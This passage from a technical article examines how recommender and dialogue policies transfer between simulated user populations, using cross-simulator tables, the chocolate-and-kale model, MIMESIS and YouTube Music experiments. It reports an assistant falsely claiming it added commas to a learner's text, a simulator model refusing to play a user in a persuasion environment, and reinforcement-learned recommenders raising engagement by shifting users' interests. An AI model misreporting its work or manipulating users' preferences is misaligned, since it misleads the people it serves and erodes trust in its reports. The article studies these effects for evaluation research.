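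The researchers scored each method in the world it was set up for, so the two columns contain matched returns, one for each population, and don't test transfer. The random policy's click rate nearly doubles from the left column to the right, so users with strong preferences also click more on whatever they see.

A researcher could turn this experiment into a transfer test by freezing the Q-learning policies trained on one population, running them on the other, and comparing them with policies trained on that second population. The greedy rule would have to keep using the first population's choice model and average user. If UCB1's counts start at zero for each user, it has nothing to retrain, so with the same settings its transferred and retrained returns would be equal and its avoidable loss would be zero.

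The loss might well be larger in one direction than in the other. Trying out topics seems to lose few clicks when preferences are weak, since UCB1 has the highest click rate there too. But a policy trained on users with weak preferences could also learn to show everyone the same good items, because that works almost as well. That policy would then miss most of UCB1's gain on users with strong preferences. The test should therefore train on each group and evaluate on the other.

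The researchers could vary the items as well as the users when creating the two populations. If the items differ, a transfer test would have to use the same items for both populations, or it would also measure the effect of changing the catalogue.

### Chocolate, kale and how fast users forget

RecSim's chocolate-and-kale world is based on work by Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*. In its simplest form, the recommender shows either pure chocolate or pure kale at each step, so the user's running total x shrinks by the factor β and then moves down or up by 1. Satisfaction is

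$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau x}},$$

and expected engagement is 8s for chocolate and 2s for kale. Here τ says how strongly satisfaction responds to the total. In their experiment, β = 0.9 and τ = 0.25.

With these values, a user who sees only chocolate ends up with a total of −10 and a satisfaction of 0.08, while one who sees only kale ends up with 10 and 0.92. Mladenov and colleagues found that kale is the better item when satisfaction is low and chocolate is better when it's high. Among repeating patterns of up to four items, the best is two kale items followed by one chocolate.

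If users forget faster, with β = 0.5, their totals stay between −2 and 2, so their satisfaction stays between 0.38 and 0.62 in the long run. Chocolate does these users little lasting damage, and the best pattern is to recommend it every time.

Mladenov and colleagues don't test a policy on users with a different β, but their equations are simple enough that we can calculate the result. The table gives long-run average engagement per step.

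| Policy | Slow forgetting, β = 0.9 | Fast forgetting, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always chocolate | 0.61 | 3.02 |
| Always kale | 1.85 | 1.24 |
| Kale, chocolate, repeated | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Kale, kale, chocolate, repeated | 2.86 | 2.26 |
| Chocolate only when satisfaction is above 0.715 | 2.86 | 1.24 |

A policy trained on simulated users who forget quickly learned to show them only chocolate. It scores 3.02 on those users but 0.61 on users who forget slowly. Retraining on the slower-forgetting users would raise the score to 2.86, so 2.25 of the 2.41 drop is avoidable.

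In the other direction, from slow forgetters to fast ones, the loss depends on how the policy decides when to show chocolate. The last two policies in the table behave identically with slow forgetters, because satisfaction passes the 0.715 threshold after every second kale item, so their matched returns are the same. With fast forgetters, satisfaction never gets that high, so the threshold policy shows only kale and earns 1.24, while the fixed rotation earns 2.26.

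The frozen policy does worse here because it sees the user's true satisfaction and waits for a level that these users can't reach. In practice, satisfaction is hidden and the recommender has to estimate it. If it estimated satisfaction from its record of what it had shown, still assuming β = 0.9, it would keep to the rotation and earn 2.26.

Real users may change much more slowly than any in the table. Mladenov and colleagues cite experiments in which ad quality and the diversity of YouTube recommendations changed users' responses gradually, over months in the case of ads. They say recommendations can matter over as many as 10,000 to 100,000 interactions. But with β = 0.9, about half of an item's effect is gone after seven more items. A test with β between 0.5 and 0.9 would provide little evidence about users who take months to change.

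Training is also difficult when satisfaction changes slowly, because a single recommendation has a small effect on the long-term return. Mladenov and colleagues added noise to the recommender's observations of satisfaction and trained ten policies. The estimated values of chocolate and kale became almost indistinguishable except at the highest satisfaction levels, and the policies performed very poorly.

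Making the recommender repeat each choice for several steps nearly doubled the return in the best case. If a researcher retrains without such a remedy, the retrained policy's return may be so low that the avoidable loss looks small.

The remedy relies on users changing slowly. Mladenov and colleagues prove that repeating each choice k times reduces discounted return by at most 2kL/(1−γ), where L bounds how much an action's long-term value can change in one step. If users can change abruptly, L is larger and the guarantee is weaker. The training method, as well as the frozen policy, is therefore worth testing on users who change at different speeds.

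### Changes from outside and changes the policy causes

People become more interested in football during a World Cup, whatever a recommender shows them. In the transition model p(z′ | z, A, c), an outside change like this doesn't depend on the slate A or the choice c. A tester can simulate the users' interests once and replay them for every policy, so all policies face the same population at each step.

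Other changes happen because of the recommendations. For a policy that chooses its slate from the user's current state, the share of users in state z′ at step t is

$$d_t^\pi(z')=\sum_z d_{t-1}^\pi(z)\sum_{A,c}\pi(A\mid z)\,p(c\mid A,z)\,p(z'\mid z,A,c).$$

The policy π appears on the right-hand side, so the population depends on it. Two policies that start with identical users may serve different ones a few steps later. The frozen policy and the retrained policy it is compared with can therefore be evaluated on different populations, even though they run in the same simulator.

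Reweighting by user type still works if the types describe users at the start of a session, because each type's return then includes the effects of any later change in interests. It doesn't work if the types describe current interests, because the policy can change the weights during the test, for example by shifting users' interest from cooking to football.

The policy that served users before the test also affects the result. Suppose a test switches slow forgetters who have seen only chocolate to kale. These users are so dissatisfied that the first kale item produces engagement of 0.15, compared with 0.61 for another chocolate item. Kale's total engagement overtakes chocolate's only at the ninth recommendation. A shorter test would favour chocolate, although kale produces three times as much engagement in the long run.

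### When a higher return comes from changing the user

If a policy can shift interests, it can raise its return by making users easier to please. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates this. It represents a user's interests as a direction on a circle, and engagement is higher when an item points the same way. After each choice, users move towards interests they expect the recommender to satisfy, while also trying to stay engaged under their current ones.

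In the simulation, users whose interests lie in certain directions choose more predictably by design, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. A policy trained with reinforcement learning shifted almost everyone's interests toward one of these directions. A myopic policy did the same to a lesser degree.

To see how far engagement depended on this shift, Carroll and colleagues also scored the chosen items against the user's initial interests and against the interests the user would have developed with random slates. They call the changes under random slates natural preference shifts. These roughly approximate change from outside, although random slates influence people too.

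| Policy | Engagement | Scored by initial interests | Scored by interests after random slates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-sighted, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-sighted policy got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but the items users ended up choosing had about zero value under their original preferences. Training on the sum of the three scores mostly prevented this, but engagement fell slightly below the myopic policy's.

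If a transfer test records only engagement, any engagement that a long-sighted policy gains by shifting users' interests would count as good service. If a frozen policy shifted new users' interests less effectively than a retrained one, its lower engagement would count as avoidable loss, even if the users were better off. When the transition model allows such shifts, a test should also report users' final interests and score the recommended items against their initial ones. Scoring by initial interests isn't right in every case either, because people also acquire tastes they are glad to have.

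### Estimating how interests move

Outside a simulation, nobody knows the true transition model, which describes how users' interests move. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained a neural network to predict users' choices from recorded sessions. They used 10,000 sessions of ten steps each, collected under a mixture of earlier policies, with 7,500 for training and 2,500 for checking. The network learned how interests move, but the researchers supplied the correct choice model.

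They then trained a long-sighted policy on the learned users and ran it on the original ones. This is a proper frozen-policy test of a change in the transition model, with a policy trained on the original users for comparison. The table shows the engagement of both policies and the learned model's estimates of it.

| Policy trained on | Engagement with original users | Estimate from learned model |
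|---|---|---|
| Original users | 7.49 | 5.58 |
| Learned users | 6.40 | 6.49 |

The policy trained on learned users had an estimated engagement of 6.49, close to its actual engagement of 6.40. Training on the original users would have reached 7.49, so using learned users reduced engagement by 1.09, or 15%. An accurate estimate of a policy's engagement is therefore not enough to show that the learned model is good enough for training.

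The learned model also ranks the two policies in the wrong order. It underestimates the better policy by 1.91, probably because that policy leads users into situations that are rare in the recorded sessions. The other policy could learn only from the model's predictions, so its training could not reflect the higher engagement in those situations.

The policy trained on learned users got less engagement than the one trained on the original users, and it also scored worse when judged by users' initial interests (−1.24 compared with −0.08). Its lower engagement therefore doesn't only reflect less success at shifting users' interests.

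Carroll and colleagues emphasise that the learned model correctly ranks policies trained on all three scores above those trained on engagement alone. It does so by a large margin for both sets of training users. When tested on the original users, the policies trained on all three scores total 16.05 if they were trained on those users and 15.52 if they were trained on learned ones, an avoidable loss of 0.53, or about 3%. Keeping users close to their initial interests may also keep them in situations the model has seen more often, though one experiment can't establish that.

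Errors in the choice model would add to these losses. In a separate test, the researchers gave the network an incorrect choice model, and it still predicted interests almost as well as exact calculations that used the true transition model. The better the choice model, the better the network predicted choices in sessions it hadn't trained on. Predicting real users' clicks can therefore help check a choice model, even though their interests can't be observed.

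The experiment favours the learned model in some ways, because the policies could choose from only six kinds of slate and sessions were short. It is unfavourable in another, because the researchers chose a world where shifting users' interests is rewarded. The "original users" are also simulated, so the 15% isn't an estimate for real people.

### Training on many user populations

If nobody knows how users will change, a researcher can train a policy on many simulated populations. The policy can be trained either as a single compromise that suits them all, or to infer which kind of user it is serving and adapt to them.

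The chocolate and kale example shows how much a policy can gain by recognizing which group a user belongs to. Suppose half the users forget slowly and half forget fast. Among repeating patterns of up to four items, the best single pattern for everyone is to alternate kale and chocolate, which averages 2.61. Serving each group its own best pattern raises the average to 2.94.

The policy needs several responses to tell slow forgetters from fast ones reliably. After three chocolates from a neutral start, expected engagement with the next one is 2.69 for slow forgetters and 3.14 for fast ones, but individual responses in Mladenov and colleagues' experiment vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.5.

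A policy also needs experience with many kinds of users to learn to tell them apart. *Sim2Rec* (2023), which proposes a simulator-based approach to long-term engagement, describes the large number of online samples required as a particular drawback of reinforcement learning. A simulator can supply samples from as many user populations as the researcher defines.

A policy that does well on all its training populations can still do badly on users who fall between them. Suppose a policy has learned from users with β = 0.9 and β = 0.5, and then meets users with β = 0.7. This is interpolation, because the new value lies inside the training range. The equations give these long-run averages per step for the new users:

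| Repeated pattern | Best for | Engagement, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Kale, kale, chocolate | β = 0.9 | 2.36 |
| Chocolate | β = 0.5 | 2.42 |
| Kale, chocolate | an even mix of β = 0.9 and β = 0.5 | 2.61 |
| Kale, chocolate, chocolate | β = 0.7 | 2.68 |

A policy that sorts every user into one of the two groups it knows will show these users one of the first two patterns, and both give a lower return than the compromise. Recognizing a user's group raised the average return on the training users from 2.61 to 2.94, but it lowers the return for these users. Training on more values of β would help, because the policy could then learn that the best share of chocolate rises as users forget faster.

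To check whether the policy has learned this, the researcher has to exclude β = 0.7 and nearby values from training. The test also needs a second policy trained on the held-out users, because without its 2.68 nobody could tell whether 2.42 was poor or the best available.

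## Testing one policy against several simulated users

A frozen policy may perform well after one change in its users and badly after another, so the result of a test on a single changed group depends heavily on which change the researcher picked. A cross-simulator test covers several changes. The researcher trains one policy on each of several user simulators, freezes the policies, and runs every policy on every simulator. With three simulators, this takes three training runs and nine evaluations.

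### How to read the table

The results form a table with a row for each training simulator and a column for each evaluation simulator. Let M(i, j) be the return of the policy trained on simulator i when it serves users from simulator j. The diagonal entries M(i, i) are the matched returns. The diagonal entry in column j is also the retrained return for those users, so the table contains both kinds of loss:

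$$\text{raw drop}=M(i,i)-M(i,j),\qquad \text{avoidable loss}=M(j,j)-M(i,j).$$

The raw drop compares two entries in the same row, and the avoidable loss compares two in the same column. In the invented example below, the return is the percentage of sessions where the user finds something they want.

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 30 |
| B | 85 | 80 | 45 |
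| C | 60 | 55 | 40 |

The policy trained on A is specialised. It has the highest matched return, but it succeeds with only 50% of B's users. A policy trained on B would have succeeded with 80%, so the avoidable loss is 30 percentage points.

C's users are hard to serve, since no policy succeeds with more than 45% of them. The policy trained on A has a success rate 60 percentage points lower when it is tested on C's users instead of A's. A policy trained on C would do only 10 points better than it on C's users.

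The policy trained on B's users scores only 5 points below the policy trained on A when both are tested on A's users, and it beats the policy trained on C when both are tested on C's users. The second result can occur when users reward the recommender too rarely for it to learn much from them. The best score in the column is then a better baseline than the score on the diagonal. Against that baseline, the policy trained on A loses 15 points on C's users.

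The ranking of the policies depends on which average is used. The row averages are 70 for B, 57 for A and 52 for C. Leaving out the diagonal, so that only unfamiliar users count, puts C (57.5) well ahead of A (40), because the policy trained on C is no longer tested on the hard users. Averaging the avoidable losses removes this problem and gives 0 points for B, 20 for A and 27.5 for C.

### Six simulated restaurant customers

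Researchers were using this kind of table for dialogue systems before RecSim existed. A task-oriented dialogue system helps someone do a task through conversation, such as finding and booking a restaurant. Its policy decides what to do next, such as whether to ask about the type of food or suggest a place. In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) credit Schatzmann and colleagues with proposing "cross-model evaluation" in 2005 as a way to compare user simulators without the expense of human testers.

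Shi and colleagues built six simulators of restaurant customers. Each customer has a goal, such as booking a moderately priced Italian restaurant for five people. In five of the simulators, one part decides what the customer does next and another puts it into words. In the sixth, a single neural network does both. Three of the simulators use handwritten rules to decide, and the other three learned to decide from recorded dialogues. For the wording, the simulators use templates, sentences retrieved from real dialogues, or sentences generated by a neural network.

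The researchers trained a policy on each simulator in the same way. Each policy received 1 point for completing the task, lost 1 point for failing, and lost 0.1 points for each extra turn. They then froze the six policies and ran 200 dialogues for each pairing of policy and simulator. The table shows the percentage that succeeded.

| Trained on | Rules, templates | Rules, retrieved | Rules, generated | Learned, templates | Learned, retrieved | Learned, one network | Average |
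|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, templates | 97.5 | 54.0 | 72.5 | 98.5 | 92.5 | 77.0 | 82 |
| Rules, retrieved | 96.0 | 90.0 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 97.5 | 82.0 | 94 |
| Rules, generated | 79.0 | 78.5 | 95.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 81.5 | 88 |
| Learned, templates | 30.5 | 23.0 | 35.5 | 99.0 | 97.5 | 84.0 | 62 |
| Learned, retrieved | 30.0 | 23.0 | 30.0 | 96.5 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 57 |
| Learned, one network | 20.0 | 23.5 | 20.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 | 77.0 | 46 |

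The diagonal entry, which is the matched policy's score, is the highest in only three of the six columns, although Shi and colleagues describe the diagonal as usually the highest. In the other three columns, the best policy scores 2.5 to 7 points higher than the matched one. These differences are all less than two standard errors, so the matched policies may be as good as any other in those columns.

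The policy trained on rule-based customers with retrieved sentences does well on every simulator, with an avoidable loss of at most 1.5 points. But a researcher who tested each policy only on its own simulator would have ranked it fifth of six, because its matched success rate is 90%.

Because some of the simulators share parts, the table also shows how much each part matters. The three rule-based simulators make decisions the same way and differ only in wording. When customers switch from templates to retrieved sentences, the policy trained on templates falls from 97.5% to 54%. A policy trained on the retrieved sentences reaches 90%, so 36 points of that drop come from unfamiliar wording and are avoidable.

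Changing how customers make decisions can lower performance even more. The policy trained on learned customers who use templates succeeds with 99% of them, but with only 30.5% of rule-based customers who also use templates, an avoidable loss of 67 points. The policy trained on rule-based customers has an avoidable loss of only half a point when tested on learned customers.

Shi and colleagues trace this asymmetry to gaps in the learned customers' behaviour. The rule-based customers sometimes ask whether there is another option, because one of their rules generates that question. The learned customers ask it less often, so policies trained on them get little training in how to answer. A policy trained on customers with a wider range of behaviour can serve those with a narrower range, but not the other way round.

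In the last column, no policy succeeds with more than 84% of the customers produced by a single network. Volunteers who read the simulated dialogues gave these customers 3.18 for sticking to their goal, while the other simulators scored between 4.58 and 4.98. Some of the failures probably happened because the simulated customer departed from its assigned goal. Low success rates throughout a column may therefore be due to a faulty simulator rather than demanding users.

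### The same six policies with people

Shi and colleagues also hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to use the six systems. About 100 people tried each one and reported whether it had solved their problem. A partial solution counted as half. The table compares their answers with the simulated results. The success rates in the second column come from a separate run of 100 dialogues, so they differ slightly from the diagonal above.

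| Trained on | Success with own simulator | Average over six simulators | Problem solved, people | Satisfaction, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, templates | 98.3% | 82% | 81.4% | 4.29 |
| Rules, retrieved | 92.5% | 94% | 90.6% | 4.52 |
| Rules, generated | 98.0% | 88% | 90.4% | 4.38 |
| Learned, templates | 97.8% | 62% | 78.1% | 3.87 |
| Learned, retrieved | 96.5% | 57% | 82.3% | 4.23 |
| Learned, one network | 79.8% | 46% | 60.7% | 3.42 |

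A policy's success with its own simulator poorly predicts its success with people. The rank correlation between the two is 0.14, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. A policy's average success across all six simulators predicts its success with people better, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Both figures are rough because there are only six policies and the margins of error on people's answers are 5 to 7 points.

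The average works well here partly because it covers a mix of simulators. If Shi and colleagues had tested only on the three learned simulators, the policy trained on learned customers with templates would have come first, with an average of 93.5%, even though people ranked it fifth.

Judging the simulators by how well their dialogues read would also have been misleading. Ten volunteers gave the highest overall mark, 4.74, to the learned customers with templates. The two simulators whose policies worked best with people came fourth and fifth, with 3.74 and 3.36. Retrieved sentences made the dialogues less fluent, but they trained the policy on a wider vocabulary.

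### Three simulators in ConvLab-3

Zhu, Geishauser and colleagues (2022) ran a smaller version of the test in their paper on *ConvLab-3*, a toolkit for building dialogue systems. ABUS is a rule-based user simulator, while TUS and GenTUS learned from data. TUS produces only the customer's intended actions, and GenTUS also produces the words. The table shows the percentage of dialogues that succeeded under the toolkit's strict criterion.

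| Trained on | ABUS | TUS | GenTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABUS | 93 | 71 | 56 |
| TUS | 87 | 79 | 59 |
| GenTUS | 89 | 86 | 63 |

The policy trained on ABUS scores 37 points lower with GenTUS customers than with ABUS customers. Training on GenTUS would have recovered only 7 of those points, so most of the drop comes from GenTUS customers being harder to serve, at least with this training method. GenTUS is the best simulator to train on overall. The policy trained on it scores within 4 points of the ABUS-trained policy on ABUS and beats the TUS-trained policy on TUS by 7.

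In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, training with learned customers produced the policy that transferred best. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, training with rule-based customers did, so neither type is better in general. A simulator's range of behaviour may matter more than how it was built, although Zhu and colleagues didn't test this separately.

### Language models as customers

Many newer dialogue systems are agents, language models that can use software tools, for example to look up and change an order. Researchers often test them by having another language model play the customer. However, developers train most language models to be helpful assistants, so as customers they tend to state their needs clearly and answer every question, which real people often don't.

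In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested one agent, based on GPT-5.5, with real and simulated users on the customer-service tasks in the τ-bench benchmark. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users. Its success rate was between 82.4% and 84.4% when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, but only about 48% with two smaller models that had not been specially trained to simulate users.

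These figures form one row of a cross-simulator table, with an extra column for real people. They show that customers played by the leading models are too easy to serve, but they don't show that testing with those customers would pick the wrong agent. If every agent's success rate rose by the same 20 points, their ranking would not change.

Training on overly cooperative customers could still be harmful, because the agent gets little practice with people who withhold information or change their minds. Phan and colleagues therefore built their own simulator, MIMESIS, in three steps:

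1. They trained a language model to predict the user's next message in recorded conversations between people and assistants.
2. They added 2,155 conversations in which people had also explained why they wrote each message and what they thought of the replies.
3. They used reinforcement learning on a range of simulation tasks, one of which rewarded the model for showing 13 difficult behaviours at suitable moments. These included judging answers by unstated criteria, adding requirements late and refusing to clarify a request.

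They then froze MIMESIS and trained an agent on it. For comparison, they trained the same model with the same algorithm on users played by GPT-5.5. They tested both agents with nine other simulated users in eight environments, three of which were new to the agents. The table shows the average scores of both agents and of the model before this training.

| Evaluation user | Before training | Trained on GPT-5.5 | Trained on MIMESIS |
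|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 19.42 | 26.85 | 31.10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.08 | 25.75 | 27.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.47 | 26.53 | 29.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.51 | 26.33 | 30.88 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.06 | 24.51 | 28.21 |
| Ditto-8B | 19.53 | 27.59 | 29.76 |
| Osim-8B | 19.84 | 25.68 | 29.27 |
| HumanLM-8B | 18.40 | 26.96 | 30.67 |
| Sotopia-7B | 19.12 | 24.72 | 29.00 |
| Mean | 18.49 | 26.10 | 29.54 |

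The agent trained on MIMESIS did better than the one trained on GPT-5.5 with all nine simulated users. Training on GPT-5.5 raised the mean score by 7.6 points, and training on MIMESIS raised it by 11.1. The lead was about 3.4 points with both the five general-purpose models and the four purpose-built simulators, so it doesn't depend on one type of evaluation user.

Neither GPT-5.5 nor MIMESIS is among the evaluation users, so the table has no diagonal and we can't calculate the raw drop or the avoidable loss. We can still see which of the two simulators was better to train on.

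### How far to trust the MIMESIS result

Phan and colleagues tested their own simulator, and all the scores in the comparison come from simulated users. The result would be stronger if other researchers repeated it and if real people tried the two agents.

The nine columns are also weaker evidence than nine separate experiments because they all compare the same two trained agents. An unusually good or bad training run for either agent would affect every column. Repeating the training several times would show how much of the 3.4-point lead is due to luck.

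The lead isn't consistent across environments either. In FunctionGym, the agent trained on MIMESIS did better with all nine users, often scoring at least three times as much. In TurtleGym, it did worse with six of the nine. The environments use different scales, and the reported averages don't match the means of the eight scores, so some environments must be weighted more heavily than others. The agent trained on MIMESIS also has the better average rank among the study's five agents (2.15 compared with 3.42, where 1 is best), and differences in scale don't affect this measure.

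Claude Opus 5, one of the evaluation models, refused to act as the user in PersuadeGym, an environment about persuasion, so every agent scored zero there. These zeros result from the simulator's refusal and don't measure the agents' performance. A tester should report refusals separately or leave out the affected environment for every agent.

The training method also matters. Phan and colleagues trained another agent on MIMESIS using InfoPO, which rewards each turn according to how much information it gains. Its mean score over the nine users was 26.65, barely above the 26.10 of the agent trained on GPT-5.5 with the ordinary method, so training on MIMESIS did not guarantee a clear lead. Adding coaching notes based on the simulated user's private thoughts to the ordinary method raised the mean from 29.54 to 31.09.

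Phan and colleagues describe a related 2026 paper, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, in which Suh and colleagues kept the training procedure fixed, varied the simulator, and tested the resulting assistants on other simulators and with 283 people. This adds a column of results from people to the cross-simulator table, so researchers can check whether a simulator that seems good for training also produces assistants that people find better.

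### A recommendation agent with three simulated shoppers

*SimRec* trains a recommendation agent to search a product catalogue, look at details, ask questions and recommend an item. A language model plays the shopper. It is told what the shopper needs but not which product counts as correct, and it responds to a poor recommendation by explaining what is missing.

The default shopper is a model called Qwen3.6-Plus. *SimRec* also reports results with two others, on a test set of 901 shopping requests.

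| Measure | Qwen3.6-Plus | Kimi-K2.6 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking quality of search results (NDCG@100) | 35.42 | 34.41 | 36.93 |
| Suitable products found in the top 100 (Recall@100) | 77.91 | 78.69 | 79.02 |
| Final recommendation suitable (Hit@1) | 24.08 | 22.42 | 26.42 |

Changing the simulator changes the results by 0.8 to 2.3 points. The largest change, in the last row, means that 21 more requests out of 901 ended with a suitable product. This difference is at least two standard errors if no more than about 110 requests had different outcomes with the two simulators, but *SimRec* doesn't report how many did.

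It's also unclear whether *SimRec* tested one trained agent with all three simulators or trained a new agent for each. It describes the comparison as an evaluation with different simulators and keeps the rest of the setup fixed, which suggests that it used a single agent. But it concludes that the simulator can affect the policy "learned or evaluated through interaction", which could fit either setup.

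If only the evaluation simulator changed, the three results form one row of a cross-simulator table, and the differences between them are raw drops and gains for one frozen policy. If the training simulator changed too, the results form the table's diagonal, and the experiment didn't test transfer. Neither a single row nor a diagonal is enough to calculate an avoidable loss, which would require training an agent on each simulator and running all three agents on all three simulators.

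The benefit of feedback can also differ greatly between simulators even when the overall score changes little. With the default shopper, the agent's first recommendation was suitable for 20.64% of requests and its final one for 24.08%, so feedback added only 3.44 points. If only the evaluation changed and the first recommendations were equally good with all three shoppers, feedback added 1.78 points with Kimi-K2.6 and 5.78 with GLM-5.1, more than three times as much. Testers who want to measure the effect of the simulated user should therefore report results for the first and final recommendations separately.

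*SimRec* avoids the common problem of a lenient simulated shopper raising the score by accepting a poor product. The environment checks whether the recommended product is on a list of suitable ones, and it uses the same check for all three simulators.

### What carries over from dialogue to recommendation

The table works for any policy and any set of simulators. The asymmetry between training users also appears in recommendation. In the chocolate-and-kale world, moving a policy from fast forgetters to slow ones causes about three times as much avoidable loss as moving the best repeating pattern from slow forgetters to fast ones.

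In the dialogue results, policies failed when customers did things that had rarely come up in training, such as asking for another option. The equivalent in a recommender might be a user who rejects whole slates or leaves after one bad item. A developer choosing training users can first check how often each kind of response occurs in each simulator.

The returns need more work. A dialogue either completes the task or it doesn't, so success rates from different simulators are on the same scale. Returns from recommender simulators, like scores in different Atari games, need baselines before anyone can compare them. One solution is to rescale each column using the return from random slates, M(random, j), and the best return any policy achieved, M(best, j):

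$$\text{score}(i,j)=\frac{M(i,j)-M(\text{random},j)}{M(\text{best},j)-M(\text{random},j)}.$$

Suppose a policy gets 60 clicks from one simulator, where random slates get 50 and the best policy gets 100. It gets 6 clicks from another, where random slates get 2 and the best policy gets 7. Dividing the policy's gain over random slates by the best policy's gain gives scores of 0.2 and 0.8, even though the policy got ten times as many clicks from the first simulator. The score is unreliable when the best policy barely beats random slates, because small errors in the returns then change it a lot.

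The restaurant dialogues lasted at most ten turns, and the customer began with a fixed goal, so these tests don't cover some recommendation problems. A policy that succeeds with every simulated customer in a short conversation may still handle slow changes in people's interests badly. Testing for this requires some simulators with different transition models and much longer sessions.

### Why related simulators are not independent tests

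Language models may make the same mistakes when they play users, because they learn from much of the same text and developers train most of them to be helpful in similar ways. So if a policy does well with nine simulated users, that may not be strong evidence that it will also do well with people.

On τ-bench, success rates with the three leading models as simulated users were within 2 points of each other, but all were at least 18.8 points higher than the rate with people. Treating the models' agreement as a sign of accuracy would therefore have been a serious mistake, even though they come from three different companies.

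Phan and colleagues also describe a conversation in which an assistant falsely told someone learning English that it had added missing commas to their sentences. The learner thanked it and carried on chatting. When asked to write the learner's reply, all three leading models pointed out the mistake. MIMESIS accepted the assistant's claim, as the learner had.

MIMESIS also makes mistakes. In one shopping task, the instructions described the customer as private and reluctant to share information. The real participant asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave them. The customer simulated by the larger version of MIMESIS kept refusing and eventually asked for a transfer.

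A simple calculation shows how much shared errors reduce the value of extra simulators. Suppose that K simulators each estimate a policy's success rate with people, that their errors have the same variance and average zero, and that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent simulators. With nine simulators and a correlation of 0.5, this is only 1.8. However many more the researcher adds, it can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case. If all the simulators are too cooperative, their errors don't average zero, and no amount of averaging will remove the bias.

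Simulators can also be related through how researchers build and train them. MIMESIS was trained on data collected for OdysSim, which appears to have produced Osim-8B, one of the nine evaluation users. GPT-5.5 scored MIMESIS's output during training, and GPT-5.6, another evaluation user, helped define the 13 difficult behaviours. These links may have favoured the agent trained on MIMESIS. But GPT-5.6 probably has more in common with GPT-5.5 than with MIMESIS, and the agent trained on MIMESIS still led by 4.25 points when GPT-5.6 was the simulated user.

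A better set of simulators would include some with handwritten rules, some fitted to recorded behaviour, and some that use language models from several developers. Averaging the results within each group before comparing groups prevents five similar language models from outweighing one rule-based simulator. Keeping a whole group out of training is a harder test than keeping out one simulator while training on others from its group.

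Even very different simulators can miss the same problem in a policy. Zhu and colleagues point out that simulated users can handle many pieces of information in one turn, which may overwhelm people. A dialogue policy could therefore learn to say too much at once and still succeed with every simulator in the table. Their toolkit counts actions per turn to help developers notice this. A recommender tester could similarly check the length of the slates and the amount of text with each item, since simulated users may read all of it without getting tired.

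## Checks against real users

A policy that copes with every change in the simulated users can still fail with real people, because the simulated users may all share a mistake that testing in simulation won't reveal. A bad result in simulation is also hard to interpret, because the changed users may behave in a way that no real person does.

### What invented and fitted users can establish

Ie and colleagues reply that they never meant RecSim to reproduce people in full. They call its user models stylised, meaning that each one represents only a few aspects of behaviour. Researchers can use them to find out which assumptions an algorithm depends on. Ie and colleagues do not expect anyone to deploy the resulting policies, and they recommend against using the supplied models as benchmarks, except for research on the specific effects those models contain.

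This is a good answer for some conclusions. If a policy does much worse when users read from the top down, a developer has learned that the policy depends on users comparing the whole slate. The developer can fix this, perhaps by sorting the slate, without knowing how many real people read that way. If the policy does not do much worse, the developer has ruled out one weakness. Neither result estimates how many clicks the policy would get from real users, because the size of the drop depends on numbers somebody chose, such as the 0.65 in the SlateQ experiment.

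Other researchers fit their simulators to logs of real behaviour, hoping that policies trained in these simulators will work in real systems. A fitted simulator makes numerical predictions about people, and a live experiment can prove those predictions wrong. But the logs contain no responses to slates that the policy in use at the time never showed, so the simulator's predictions for those slates are still guesses.

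Comparisons with real users can support three claims, and any of them can be true without the others:

- **The simulator predicts behaviour.** Its users click, buy or leave about as often as people do.
- **The simulator ranks policies correctly.** A simulator that doubles every policy's clicks does this perfectly, although its predictions are poor.
- **The policy holds up when users change.** A simulator may be accurate about this year's users, and a policy trained on it may still fail with next year's.

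### Predicting a new policy on YouTube Music

New users of YouTube Music can scroll through a list of artists and select the ones they like. A policy decides which artists to show next, based on what the user has selected and skipped. Testing a bad policy on newcomers is a problem because each person goes through this only once. Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues therefore built simulated newcomers in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024).

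Nobody can observe a newcomer's tastes directly. The researchers took people who had already selected artists and then used the service for some weeks, and treated the artists they listened to most as their true tastes. They then fitted two neural networks to the logs:

- The user network generates a person. It draws a location and device, then produces a list of favourite artists one at a time.
- The session network takes that person, the session so far and the next artist. It gives the probability that the person selects the artist and the probability that they continue.

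The user network is a user distribution, and the session network combines a choice model with a transition model.

The method is slightly circular, because the artists people select affect what the service later recommends, and so what they listen to. Hsu and colleagues expect this effect to shrink over the weeks as people search and explore. They also assume that people look at artists one by one and never scroll back or undo a selection. This assumption is less realistic on desktop, where more artists are shown at once, so they modelled only mobile users.

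Test accounts connected the simulated newcomers to YouTube Music's production software, so the simulation included the other parts of the system that affect what a user sees. Most recommender simulators leave these parts out.

Under the policy that had produced the logs, the simulated sessions had about the right lengths and numbers of selections. The researchers then simulated a new policy, which favoured artists that users were likely to select. The table compares the two policies for one location and one device type, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

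| Source | Users | Change in artists selected | Change in artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live experiment | about 134,000 people | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
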